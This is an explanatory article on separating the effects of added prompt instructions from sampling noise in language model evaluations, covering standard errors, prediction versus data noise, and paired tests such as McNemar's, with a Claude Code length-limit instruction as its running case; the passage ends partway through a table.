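# Separating prompt-induced behaviour shifts from sampling noise in language model evaluations

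## Adding an instruction to a prompt and measuring what else changes

Developers add instructions to prompts to change some feature of a language model's answers, such as their length, tone or format. An added instruction sometimes has side effects, which are changes the developer did not intend. For example, a model asked to be brief may also write worse code. To look for side effects, an evaluator runs the model on the same test questions with and without the instruction and compares the scores. Scores differ somewhat even between two runs of the same prompt, because language models answer partly at random. A lower score after adding an instruction could therefore be due to the instruction or to chance, and the evaluator needs statistics to decide between them.

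### The Claude Code length limit of April 2026

Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic that lets Claude models read, write and run code for a user. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the text a developer places before the user's input. Opus 4.7 tended to write more than its predecessor, and the line was one of several measures to shorten its output. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published a week later, the line instructed the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" (a tool call is a model's request to, for example, run a command or open a file) and to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more.

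Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks, and its evaluations showed no drop in scores. While investigating user complaints that Claude Code had become worse, its engineers ran ablations, removing individual lines from the system prompt and scoring the models again on a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6 scored 3% lower with the instruction. Anthropic withdrew it on April 20, four days after shipping it.

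The instruction shortened the text, as intended, but also made the coding worse. These effects need separate measurements, because a word count would have detected only the shorter text.

The users' complaints are weak evidence about the effect of the length limit in the prompt. Anthropic traced them to three changes, and most of the complaint period came before the length limit was added. By April 10, Anthropic had already undone the other two changes, a lower default reasoning effort and a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a user who wrote a script to counteract the verbosity instructions and reported better output. The article treats this as validating Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's impression, with no run of the same tasks under the old prompt, is too weak to validate it.

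The ablation is better evidence, but Anthropic published little about it. The company did not name the evaluation, give the number of questions, report error bars, or specify whether the 3% drop was relative or in percentage points. From a starting score of 60%, a drop of three percentage points leads to 57%, and a relative drop of 3% leads to 58.2%. Two models showed the same drop, which makes a fluke less likely. But both were tested on the same evaluation, so if its questions happened to be harder to answer briefly, both scores would have fallen. The evaluation also drew attention because it showed a drop, and the more evaluations a team runs, the more likely it is that a score falls by chance on one of them. Anthropic added that the line did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so the measured effect might not appear in a different prompt. Removing one sentence had little downside,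 so acting on thin evidence was reasonable, even though that evidence leaves open whether the sentence lowered the score.

*Token Signatures of Code* (2026), a comparison of the code that different models write, tests a similar instruction and compares its effect with an ordinary rerun. The researchers added to Claude's prompt a request to keep output minimal, then generated a new batch of code. A classifier told the new batch from the old one with 100% accuracy, largely by counting uses of "print", the command that displays text. The instruction was meant to have this effect, but the batches remained easy to separate after the researchers removed "print" from the analysis. Two measures of separability, which they call robustness and concentration, were 106.3 and 55.1, compared with 1.0 and 7.4 for two batches from the unchanged prompt. A single rerun is a small sample of how much runs vary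 by themselves, but the gap is so wide that chance is an unlikely explanation. The comparison concerns style and doesn't show whether the code got worse.

### Why scores vary when the prompt stays the same

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every token it could write next, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. If "return" has a probability of 0.7 and "print" a probability of 0.2, about seven runs in ten will continue with "return" and two with "print". The model then uses the text so far, including the drawn token, to compute the next set of probabilities. One early draw can therefore lead two runs of the same prompt to produce different programs, one that passes its tests and one that fails.

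*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, criticises the common practice of treating models as deterministic functions, which always return the same output for the same input. It lists hardware, test environments, evaluation procedures and token sampling among the sources of variation.

The choice of questions also adds uncertainty to a score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school mathematics problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A score is the average of the metric over all the questions, usually the percentage that the model got right. The paper describes the questions in any benchmark as effectively a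 sample from a much larger set that could have served the purpose. A score is therefore an estimate, and it would have been different if the model's answers had been sampled again or other questions had been chosen.

Small benchmarks give very imprecise estimates. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 attempted 45 tasks in several configurations. With a year-old release of Claude Code, it passed 34 tasks (75.6%). The 95% interval, a range of plausible values for the underlying pass rate, was 61.3 to 85.8%. Runs with the newer release passed 35 or 36 tasks. Each task is worth 2.2 percentage points, while the interval is more than 24 points wide.

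### Basic statistical terms

Miller (2024) argued in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that evaluations are experiments and that evaluators should analyse them with the methods other sciences use. In an invented example, a benchmark has n = 400 questions, each scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The model answers 280 correctly under prompt A, the baseline, and 268 under prompt B, which is prompt A plus a request for brevity. Effects are always B minus A, so the observed effect on accuracy is −3 percentage points.

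The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number: 280/400 = 0.70 under A and 268/400 = 0.67 under B.

The variance measures how spread out the scores are, and is their average squared distance from the mean. Under A, 280 scores are 0.3 above the mean and 120 are 0.7 below it, so the variance is (280 × 0.09 + 120 × 0.49)/400 = 0.21. For scores that are all 0 or 1, the variance also equals the mean times one minus the mean, here 0.70 × 0.30.

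The standard error is the typical distance, caused by chance, between an estimate and the value it estimates. For a mean, it equals the square root of the variance divided by n, so for prompt A it is √(0.21/400) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. Because n is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. In Miller's fictional comparison, the standard error is 0.7 points for a score on 5,000 mathematics problems and about 3 points for a score on 164 programming problems.

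When the sample is large, a 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. Under A, the interval is 65.5 to 74.5%. For samples as small as 45 tasks, other formulas work better, and Wilson's formula gives the interval of 61.3 to 85.8% above. If researchers computed such intervals repeatedly in valid applications, 95% of them on average would contain the true value, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The 95% is not the probability that one particular interval contains it. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, considers this distinction largely irrelevant to practical decisions and worries more about charts whose error bars span only one standard error each way. Such a bar, 67.7 to 72.3% in the example, corresponds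 to a confidence level of about 68%, but readers tend to treat it as nearly certain to contain the true value.

The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, usually that there is no effect. Here, it is that the true difference between B and A is 0 points. An evaluator can also test other values, such as a true drop of 5 points.

The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from the hypothesis as the observed one, if the hypothesis and every other assumption of the analysis were correct. In the example it is 0.36, so if the request for brevity had no effect, about 36% of such comparisons would still show a gap of three points or more in either direction. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or lower.

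The same three-point drop gives very different p-values on benchmarks of different sizes:

| Questions (n) | Standard error of the score under A (points) | 95% interval for B minus A (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | −15.9 to +9.9 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 2.3 | −9.4 to +3.4 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | −7.1 to +1.1 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | −4.8 to −1.2 | 0.001 |

These figures treat the two runs as independent. Both prompts were tested on the same questions, and an analysis that pairs the results by question usually gives narrower intervals. The table still shows why the missing number of questions matters so much in the Claude Code case. Sampling noise could easily produce a three-point drop on a few hundred questions but would rarely produce one on several thousand.

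A false positive, or Type I error, is a significant result where no effect exists. With the threshold at 0.05, an evaluator who tests 100 instructions that have no effect should expect about five to look harmful or helpful. A false negative, or Type II error, is a failure to detect a real effect. If the request for brevity really lowers the score by three points, the kind of test shown in the table, run on 400 questions, will miss the drop about 85 times in 100.

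### What a p-value is not

A p-value of 0.36 does not mean there is a 36% chance that the request for brevity is harmless. The calculation assumes that the request is harmless, so it cannot also give the probability that it is. In March 2016 the American Statistical Association published six principles on p-values because researchers so often misused them. One, as listed in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016), is that a p-value does not measure the probability that the hypothesis is true, or that chance alone produced the data.

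A high p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis either. Greenland and colleagues point out that the same data usually fit many other hypotheses as well or better. In the example with 400 questions, the p-value is 0.36 for the hypothesis of no effect and about 0.54 for a true five-point drop, so a result that an evaluator might report as "no significant change" fits a five-point drop better than no drop.

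A low p-value does not establish that an effect is large or important, since even a trivial difference will be statistically significant on a big enough benchmark. Its interpretation also depends on how the evaluator chose what to report. If a team runs twenty evaluations and publishes the one with the lowest p-value, that p-value no longer has its ordinary meaning. The American Statistical Association further advised against basing business or policy decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, which applies to deciding whether to keep an instruction.

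Training does not reliably prevent these mistakes. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians, statisticians and methodology teachers, and reports misreadings in every group. Participants made fewer errors of some kinds when results were presented as an effect with a confidence interval, but error rates stayed high.

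### How often evaluators report uncertainty

Bean and colleagues searched the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences up to 2024, and 29 expert reviewers examined the 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. Only 16.0% of the papers, about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That count is generous because error bars alone were enough to qualify. It is also approximate because agreement was only moderate when the team had a sample of 46 papers reviewed a second time (a kappa of 0.524 across all the questions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review does not cover benchmarks that companies release without peer review, or the internal tests that precede a change to a product's prompt.

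Company practice is harder to survey. Arawjo noticed more error bars in AI developers' charts in 2026 than before, nearly all of them standard errors and many unlabelled. Statements about prompts often come with no measure of uncertainty. Anthropic announced in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 24, 2026) that it had cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". It gave neither the number of questions nor an interval, so readers cannot tell how large a loss the evaluations could have detected, and a smaller loss may still exist.

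## Noise from the answers and noise from the choice of questions

The standard error of 2.3 points in the 400-question example reflects both the random sampling of answers and the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise, respectively. Asking the model the same questions again and averaging the scores reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

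### Variance within and between questions

Miller writes the score on question i as sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is the average score the model would get over endless attempts at that question, and εᵢ is the random difference between one attempt's score and that average. If answers are right or wrong, xᵢ is the probability of a right answer. For a question the model answers correctly 80% of the time, xᵢ is 0.8, and εᵢ is +0.2 after a right answer and −0.8 after a wrong one.

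Miller also treats the benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, hypothetical population of similar questions. By the law of total variance, the variance of the score on a randomly drawn question is then the sum of two parts:

Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]

Var(x) is the data variance, which measures how much the probability of success differs from question to question. σᵢ² is the variance of repeated attempts at question i, and equals xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) for right-or-wrong answers. Its average over all questions, E[σᵢ²], is the prediction variance. Dividing each of these two variances by n gives its contribution to the variance of the benchmark score, and the square root of that contribution is the corresponding standard error.

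In Miller's worked example, the probabilities of success, x, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their mean is 1/2 and the mean of their squares is 1/3, so the data variance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The prediction variance is the mean of x(1 − x), which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The two add up to 1/4, the variance of any right-or-wrong score with a mean of 50%.

Other benchmarks with the same mean can divide that 1/4 differently. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for n = 400 and one answer per question:

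| Probability of success | Data variance | Prediction variance | Standard error from data noise | Standard error from prediction noise | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 on half the questions, 1 on the rest | 1/4 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 on every question | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The variances add up, but the standard errors do not, because they are square roots.

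Real benchmarks differ in the same way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives an example in *New Report*, a summary of its work on evaluation statistics. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. Their results were more consistent on any one table problem than on any one argument, but their performance varied more between table problems than between arguments.

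One answer per question is not enough to separate the two parts, since all three benchmarks in the table would produce about 200 right answers and 200 wrong ones. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) met this limit in *Brittlebench*, where they tested models on reworded versions of the same questions but sampled only one answer per version. Up to half of the variance in a model's correctness lay within questions, and they treat that share as an upper bound on the effect of wording because they could not separate out the sampling noise. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts explained 4.2% of the variance in the number of ideas that models produced, while repeated sampling from the same model explained 33.7%. Someone comparing prompts with one sample each could easily mistake some of that sampling variation for an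 effect of the prompt.

With K answers per question, an evaluator can estimate both the prediction variance and the data variance. To estimate the prediction variance, the evaluator computes the variance of the K scores on each question, with K − 1 in the denominator, and averages it over the questions. The variance of the question averages overstates the data variance, because an average of a few answers is itself noisy, so the evaluator subtracts the prediction variance divided by K. In Miller's example with K = 4, the question averages have a variance of 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8, which is 50% more than the true data variance of 1/12. The correction matters most when data noise is small. In Wang's test with K = 5 on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, omitting the correction gave errors of about 70% in the data variance between two models, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

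### Reruns on the same questions

A common way to produce error bars is to run the benchmark several times and measure how much the total score varies. Only the εᵢ change between runs, while every xᵢ stays the same, so reruns measure only prediction noise. In Miller's example with 400 questions, the rerun scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, while the full standard error is 2.5. A model that always gives the same answers would get the same score every time.

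Wang gives the example of two such deterministic models answering 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and rerunning them would give exactly the same scores. But if each model has an even chance of being right on a newly drawn question, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. If their successes are also unrelated, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 7, so the lower-scoring model could easily come out ahead on another 100 questions.

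The scatter of a few total scores is a crude measure even of prediction noise, because it leaves out the results on individual questions. Wang simulated 100 questions with five answers each and estimated the prediction variance first from the five totals and then from the question-level results. The estimates from totals had about 500 times the variance of the question-level estimates.

Published error bars often rest on reruns. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites the system cards that OpenAI publishes with its models. OpenAI resamples the attempts at each problem and warns that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, also counts only variation between attempts at the same tasks. Its intervals don't overlap for 4 of the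 16 pairs of neighbouring models, whereas the wider intervals in Messing's reanalysis overlap for all 16. The wider intervals also allow for differences between harnesses, the programs that supply a model with tools and instructions, so data noise accounts for only part of the change. Messing's advice to treat intervals based on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty still applies.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

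Whether data noise belongs in the error bar depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's expected performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its expected performance on all potential questions similar to those.

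The same average score can estimate both, but with different standard errors. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed and only prediction noise counts, so the standard error is √(E[σᵢ²]/(nK)). For generalized accuracy, it is √(Var(x)/n + E[σᵢ²]/(nK)). In Miller's example with 400 questions, the two develop as follows:

| Answers per question (K) | Standard error for benchmark accuracy (points) | Standard error for generalized accuracy (points) |
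|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

Sampling more answers to each question can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as the evaluator likes, but the standard error for generalized accuracy can fall below 1.4 points, the contribution of data noise, only if the evaluator adds questions.

Two systems can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose two systems like the one in the table each answer every question 100 times and score two points apart. If the evaluator treats their scores as independent, the gap is about seven standard errors for benchmark accuracy and about one for generalized accuracy. The higher-scoring system is almost certainly better on these 400 questions, but the benchmark may have included more of the questions that suit it. Wang's deterministic models are the extreme case,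 because their two-point gap in benchmark accuracy is certain but provides almost no evidence of a gap in generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks, and NIST notes that some pairs of models may show this pattern on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. NIST also points out that the usual formula, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The earlier 400-question example used this formula, so its intervals described generalized accuracy. The report favours mixed models, a regression method that can narrow the intervals further but requires more assumptions.

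Psychologists faced the same problem decades earlier. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) recounts Clark's 1973 thought experiment, in which two experimenters ask whether people perform a task better with nouns than with verbs. Each tests a different random sample of words and wants to draw a conclusion about all nouns and verbs. An analysis that treats the sampled words as the only ones of interest cannot support that conclusion. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, and *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies the same criticism to language model benchmarks.

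A claim about a side effect usually concerns generalized accuracy. For example, "the request for brevity makes the model worse at coding" is about the tasks users will bring, few of which are in the benchmark. The error bar for such a claim should therefore include data noise.

Benchmark accuracy is enough when the only questions that matter are the ones in the benchmark. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with public questions, where a candidate needs to know exactly those questions. Similarly, many software teams keep a regression suite, a fixed set of tasks that their product must continue to handle. A team that only wants to know whether an instruction makes the model fail more often on those tasks can ignore data noise and sample enough answers to make prediction noise small. A drop on the suite can justify removing the instruction, but it doesn't show that the instruction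 harms coding in general.

Generalized accuracy is also limited, because nobody draws benchmark questions at random from a list of all similar questions. The wider population is therefore whatever questions the benchmark resembles. An interval computed from short Python puzzles doesn't apply to work on a large codebase, even if the evaluator calls both "coding". Messing makes the same point about a toxicity benchmark that leaves out coded hate speech, whose estimates would be precise but incomplete.

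### Measurements of the two kinds of noise

The law of total variance also applies to the paired difference, the score under prompt B minus the score under prompt A on the same question. The data variance then measures how much the instruction's true effect differs between questions. If the instruction lowered the probability of success by three percentage points on every question, the data variance of the difference would be zero. The prediction variance of the difference is the sum of the prediction variances under A and B, because the model's answers to the two prompts are separate random draws.

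Wang measured these quantities for more than 100,000 pairs of models, or of versions of one model, across many benchmarks. With one answer per question, the variance of the paired difference was usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of the models. A single model's score has that same variance, so the difference has roughly the same standard error. At 70% accuracy on 400 questions, this rule gives a standard error of 2.3 points, compared with 3.2 points when the evaluator treats the two runs as independent.

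The rule follows from how success probabilities tend to be distributed. Models almost always solve some questions and almost always fail others, with fewer in between, and Wang found that a U-shaped Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution fits this pattern well. Under that distribution, a single model's variance of p(1 − p) is half data variance and half prediction variance. If the same questions are hard for both models, subtracting their scores cancels the data variance and adds their prediction variances, which gives p(1 − p) again. The rule fails for models that score near chance on multiple-choice tests. It also failed for two entries on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs, because both entries came from a system that applied a fixed filter instead of sampling a fresh answer.

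The total noise is predictable, but its split between prediction noise and data noise varies. On MATH500, the standard error from prediction noise was typically at least twice that from data noise, which makes its variance at least four times as large. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the split depended on temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. Prediction noise was larger at 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but the totals were similar.

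Miller gives an example in which lowering the temperature leaves the total variance unchanged. For a true-or-false question answered in one token, a temperature of zero turns any probability of success above 0.5 into 1 and any below it into 0. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, prediction variance falls from 1/6 to 0 and data variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total stays at 1/4. The scores become more repeatable, but they are no better as estimates of performance on other questions.

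Data noise was smallest, relative to prediction noise, when the models were closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a model, on SWE-bench Verified. Data noise contributed a standard error about one sixth as large as prediction noise did, so it made up less than 3% of the total variance. With one answer per question, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance. Averaging over five successive checkpoints reduced prediction noise and raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

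All of these measurements come from tests of correctness, so they may not carry over to side effects on tone, refusals or other behaviour. Wang also did not adjust for groups of related questions.

### Two prompts given to one model

Two prompts given to the same model may resemble the two training runs from one checkpoint. The model's weights are the same under both prompts, so mostly the same questions should be easy or hard for it. If the instruction has little effect on most questions, the paired difference will contain little data noise, and repeated sampling could reveal a much smaller side effect than a single evaluation run could. This is an inference from Wang's results, which compare models and training runs, not prompts.

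Some evidence on wording supports this. Messing analysed scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the estimated score. Everything related to prompt wording accounted for 2.7%, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. But these wordings all asked for the same task in the same answer format, and Messing had excluded a fifth wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many responses to that prompt were cut off before they reached an answer, and scoring them as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance to 70%.

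An instruction can also help on some questions and hurt on others. A word limit might leave short tasks unaffected and spoil long ones, so the measured effect would depend heavily on how many long tasks the benchmark contains. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, found uneven effects from a much smaller change. They asked the 2024 model GPT-4o each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question". Accuracy on one question differed by 61 percentage points between the prompts, and on another by 63 points in the opposite direction. Over the whole benchmark, the differences largely cancelled out.

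The ten largest differences in each direction alone imply data noise of at least 0.8 points in the overall comparison. With 100 answers per question and prompt, prediction noise could be at most 0.5 points, so the choice of questions was the larger source of uncertainty. With a single answer, it could have been as high as 5 points, and the same data noise might have been minor by comparison.

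## Comparing two prompts on the same questions

Comparing two prompts question by question largely cancels the differences in difficulty between the questions, so the same data can reveal smaller effects.

Take an invented benchmark of n = 500 questions, with one answer per question under each prompt (K = 1). The model answers 400 questions correctly under A (80%) and 385 under B (77%), so the observed effect is −3 percentage points. It lost 40 questions, which it answered correctly under A and wrongly under B, and gained 25, which it answered wrongly under A and correctly under B:

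| | Right under B | Wrong under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Wrong under A | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Total | 385 | 115 | 500 |

### The paired standard error

An evaluator who has only the two accuracies must treat the runs as independent and add their variances. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.77 × 0.23/500), or about 2.6 points, and the 95% interval is −3.0 ± 5.1 points.

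An evaluator who has the results for each question can use the paired differences instead. The difference is −1 on the 40 lost questions, +1 on the 25 gained ones and 0 on the other 435. Its mean is −15/500 = −0.03 and the mean of its squares is 65/500 = 0.13, so its variance is 0.13 − 0.03² = 0.1291. The paired standard error is √(0.1291/500), or about 1.6 points, and the 95% interval is −3.0 ± 3.1 points. The interval still barely includes zero, and it also includes a loss of six points.

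The general formula shows where the reduction comes from. If A and B stand for the scores on one question under the two prompts, then

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much the two scores rise and fall together. For right-or-wrong answers, it equals the share of questions that are right under both prompts minus the product of the two accuracies. Here it is 0.72 − 0.80 × 0.77 = 0.104. The formula then gives 0.16 + 0.1771 − 0.208 = 0.1291, as before. If success under A were unrelated to success under B, the covariance would be zero, and the model would have lost about 92 questions and gained about 77.

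The unpaired variance is 2.6 times the paired variance, so an unpaired comparison would need about 1,300 questions to be as precise as the paired one. As Miller points out, the covariance comes entirely from the underlying success probabilities, so pairing reduces only data noise.

If both scores have the same variance and their correlation is r, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the variance (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, an arithmetic slip). In the 500-question example, the correlation is 0.62. A negative correlation would make the paired standard error larger than the unpaired one, but this is unlikely when one model answers the same questions twice.

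Wang calculates that two models with accuracies near 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must differ by about 12 points to reach significance in an unpaired test and by about 8 in a paired one. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares three prompts for classifying scanned documents, rejects an unpaired test as both invalid and less powerful for its design. When scores are positively correlated, the usual error of an unpaired test is to miss real effects.

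A paired comparison requires the result for every question, which published reports often leave out. When those results are missing, readers can use Wang's rule of thumb that the paired standard error is close to the standard error of one score. In the example, this rule gives 1.8 points, close to the actual 1.6.

### McNemar's test

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for this kind of table in 1947. It works as follows:

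1. Sort the questions into the two-by-two table above.
2. Set aside the 435 questions with the same result under both prompts. They add nothing to the difference in accuracy.
3. Count the discordant pairs, the questions that are right under one prompt and wrong under the other. There are 65.
4. Assume the null hypothesis that the instruction does not change accuracy. A discordant pair is then equally likely to be a loss or a gain, so the number of losses behaves like the number of heads in 65 tosses of a fair coin, with an average of 32.5.
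5. Calculate the probability of 40 or more losses. It is 0.041. Doubling it, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of 0.082.

This is the exact version of the test. The original version uses an approximation instead of the coin-toss calculation. It divides the squared difference between losses and gains by their sum, (40 − 25)²/65 = 3.46, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The p-value is 0.063. A "continuity-corrected" version first subtracts 1 from the difference, which brings the p-value back to 0.082. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, giving 0.064.

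The exact test is too cautious, even though its name makes it sound like the safest choice. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false positive rates of these versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and a significance threshold of 5%. The exact test gave false positives 2.0% of the time on average, and the continuity-corrected test 1.9%. Tests with such low false positive rates also miss more real effects. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The original test averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test, or the original one if small violations are acceptable, and advise against the other two in any situation. The averages give a lot of weight to accuracies close to 0 or 100%, where all these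 tests are most cautious.

Research on language models often follows the older practice. For example, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the continuity correction, and *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* uses the exact test.

The choice of test version can decide whether a side effect counts as significant. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, gave several OpenAI models 164 programming problems under 27 combinations of output format, persona and urgency. The 2024 model GPT-4o-mini solved 79.3% of the problems when told to answer in JSON, a structured data format. It solved 73.2% when the prompt also described it as an expert developer and stressed the importance of the task. The reported figures imply that the model lost 18 problems and gained 8 with the longer prompt. The paper gives a p-value of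 0.076, which matches the exact test, but it prints the formula for the original test, which gives 0.0499. The mid-p version gives 0.052. A drop of six points on 164 problems is borderline evidence under every version, and labelling each result "significant" or "not significant" would hide how similar they are.

Jadhav and colleagues also report a drop from 82.9% to 73.2%, with a p-value of 0.004. They chose the two prompts after seeing the scores, taking the best prompt with one constraint and the worst with three, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

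A one-sided test considers only changes in one direction. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a one-sided exact McNemar test for checking whether a compressed model has lost accuracy. In the 500-question example, this test would give a p-value of 0.041, below the usual threshold. Halving the p-value is legitimate only if the evaluator decided before seeing the results that an improvement would not count as an effect. An instruction can also raise accuracy, so a two-sided test is usually the better default for detecting side effects.

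### Other paired tests

McNemar's test requires each score to be either right or wrong. It doesn't work for the many side effects measured with graded scores, such as a quality rating from 0 to 100, or for the fractions produced by averaging several answers per question. Four other tests work on paired data more generally. All of them assume that the questions are independent, so groups of related questions require clustered versions.

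**The sign test** counts the questions on which B scored higher and those on which it scored lower, drops the ties, and compares the split with what fair coin tosses would produce. With right-or-wrong scores, it is the same as the exact McNemar test. With graded scores, it ignores the size of each difference, which can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a request for brevity raises a quality rating by 2 points on 300 questions and lowers it by 10 points on 200. The sign test strongly favours the request, even though it lowers the average rating by 2.8 points.

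**The paired permutation test** assumes that the labels "A" and "B" on a question's two scores are interchangeable if the instruction has no effect. The evaluator swaps the labels at random on about half the questions, recomputes the average difference and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these shuffled differences that are at least as large as the real one, in either direction. With right-or-wrong scores, the swaps matter only on discordant pairs, so the test is again equivalent to the exact McNemar test. With graded scores, it uses the size of each difference, and Kübler and colleagues found it more effective than converting the scores to wins and losses or to passes and fails. The null hypothesis is that the instruction leaves the whole distribution of scores on each question unchanged, which is stricter than an unchanged average. If the instruction causes many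 small gains and a few large losses that cancel out, the p-value is only approximately valid as a test of the average.

**The paired bootstrap** simulates drawing a new benchmark. The evaluator draws 500 questions at random from the existing 500, so some appear several times and others not at all, and keeps each question's two scores together. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times, calculates the average difference for each draw, and uses the middle 95% of those averages as a confidence interval. The method assumes that the sampled questions represent the wider population. It is useful for statistics without a simple standard error, such as a median or a ratio. Miller considers it unnecessary for plain averages because the standard error formula gives practically the same answer.

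**The paired t-test** divides the average difference by its paired standard error and compares the result with a t-distribution, which has slightly wider tails than the normal distribution. The average difference must be approximately normally distributed, though the individual differences need not be. This condition holds on large benchmarks unless a few extreme scores dominate.

On the 500-question example, the results depend far more on pairing than on the choice of paired test:

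| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Unpaired comparison | 0.25 |
| Paired t-test | 0.063 |
| McNemar, original | 0.063 |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.064 |
| McNemar, exact (also the sign test and the permutation test) | 0.082 |

The bootstrap gives nearly the same interval as the paired standard error. Wang shows algebraically why the methods agree. The bootstrap and the paired standard error use the observed variance of the difference, 0.1291 in the example, while the sign test uses the variance under the null hypothesis, 0.13. The two variances differ much only when the effect is large, and then the result is usually significant anyway.

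With K answers per question, the evaluator can average the scores on each question under each prompt, subtract one average from the other, and apply the t-test, bootstrap or permutation test to the n differences. Pairing individual answers adds no information, because the third answer under A has no special connection with the third answer under B. Running McNemar's test on all nK pairs as if they were separate questions would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

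The choice of test can depend on the type of score and the number of prompts. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, uses the exact McNemar test for right-or-wrong results and paired t-tests for continuous scores. For three or more prompts, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* first applies Cochran's Q, an extension of McNemar's test that checks whether any of the prompts differ.

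### Net change and turnover

The difference between gains and losses is the net change, −15 questions or −3 points in the example. Their sum is the turnover, 65 questions or 13%. The same net change can come with very different turnover. In each row below, accuracy on 500 questions falls from 80% to 77%:

| Lost | Gained | Turnover | 95% interval for B minus A (points) | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
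| 15 | 0 | 3% | −4.5 to −1.5 | 0.00006 |
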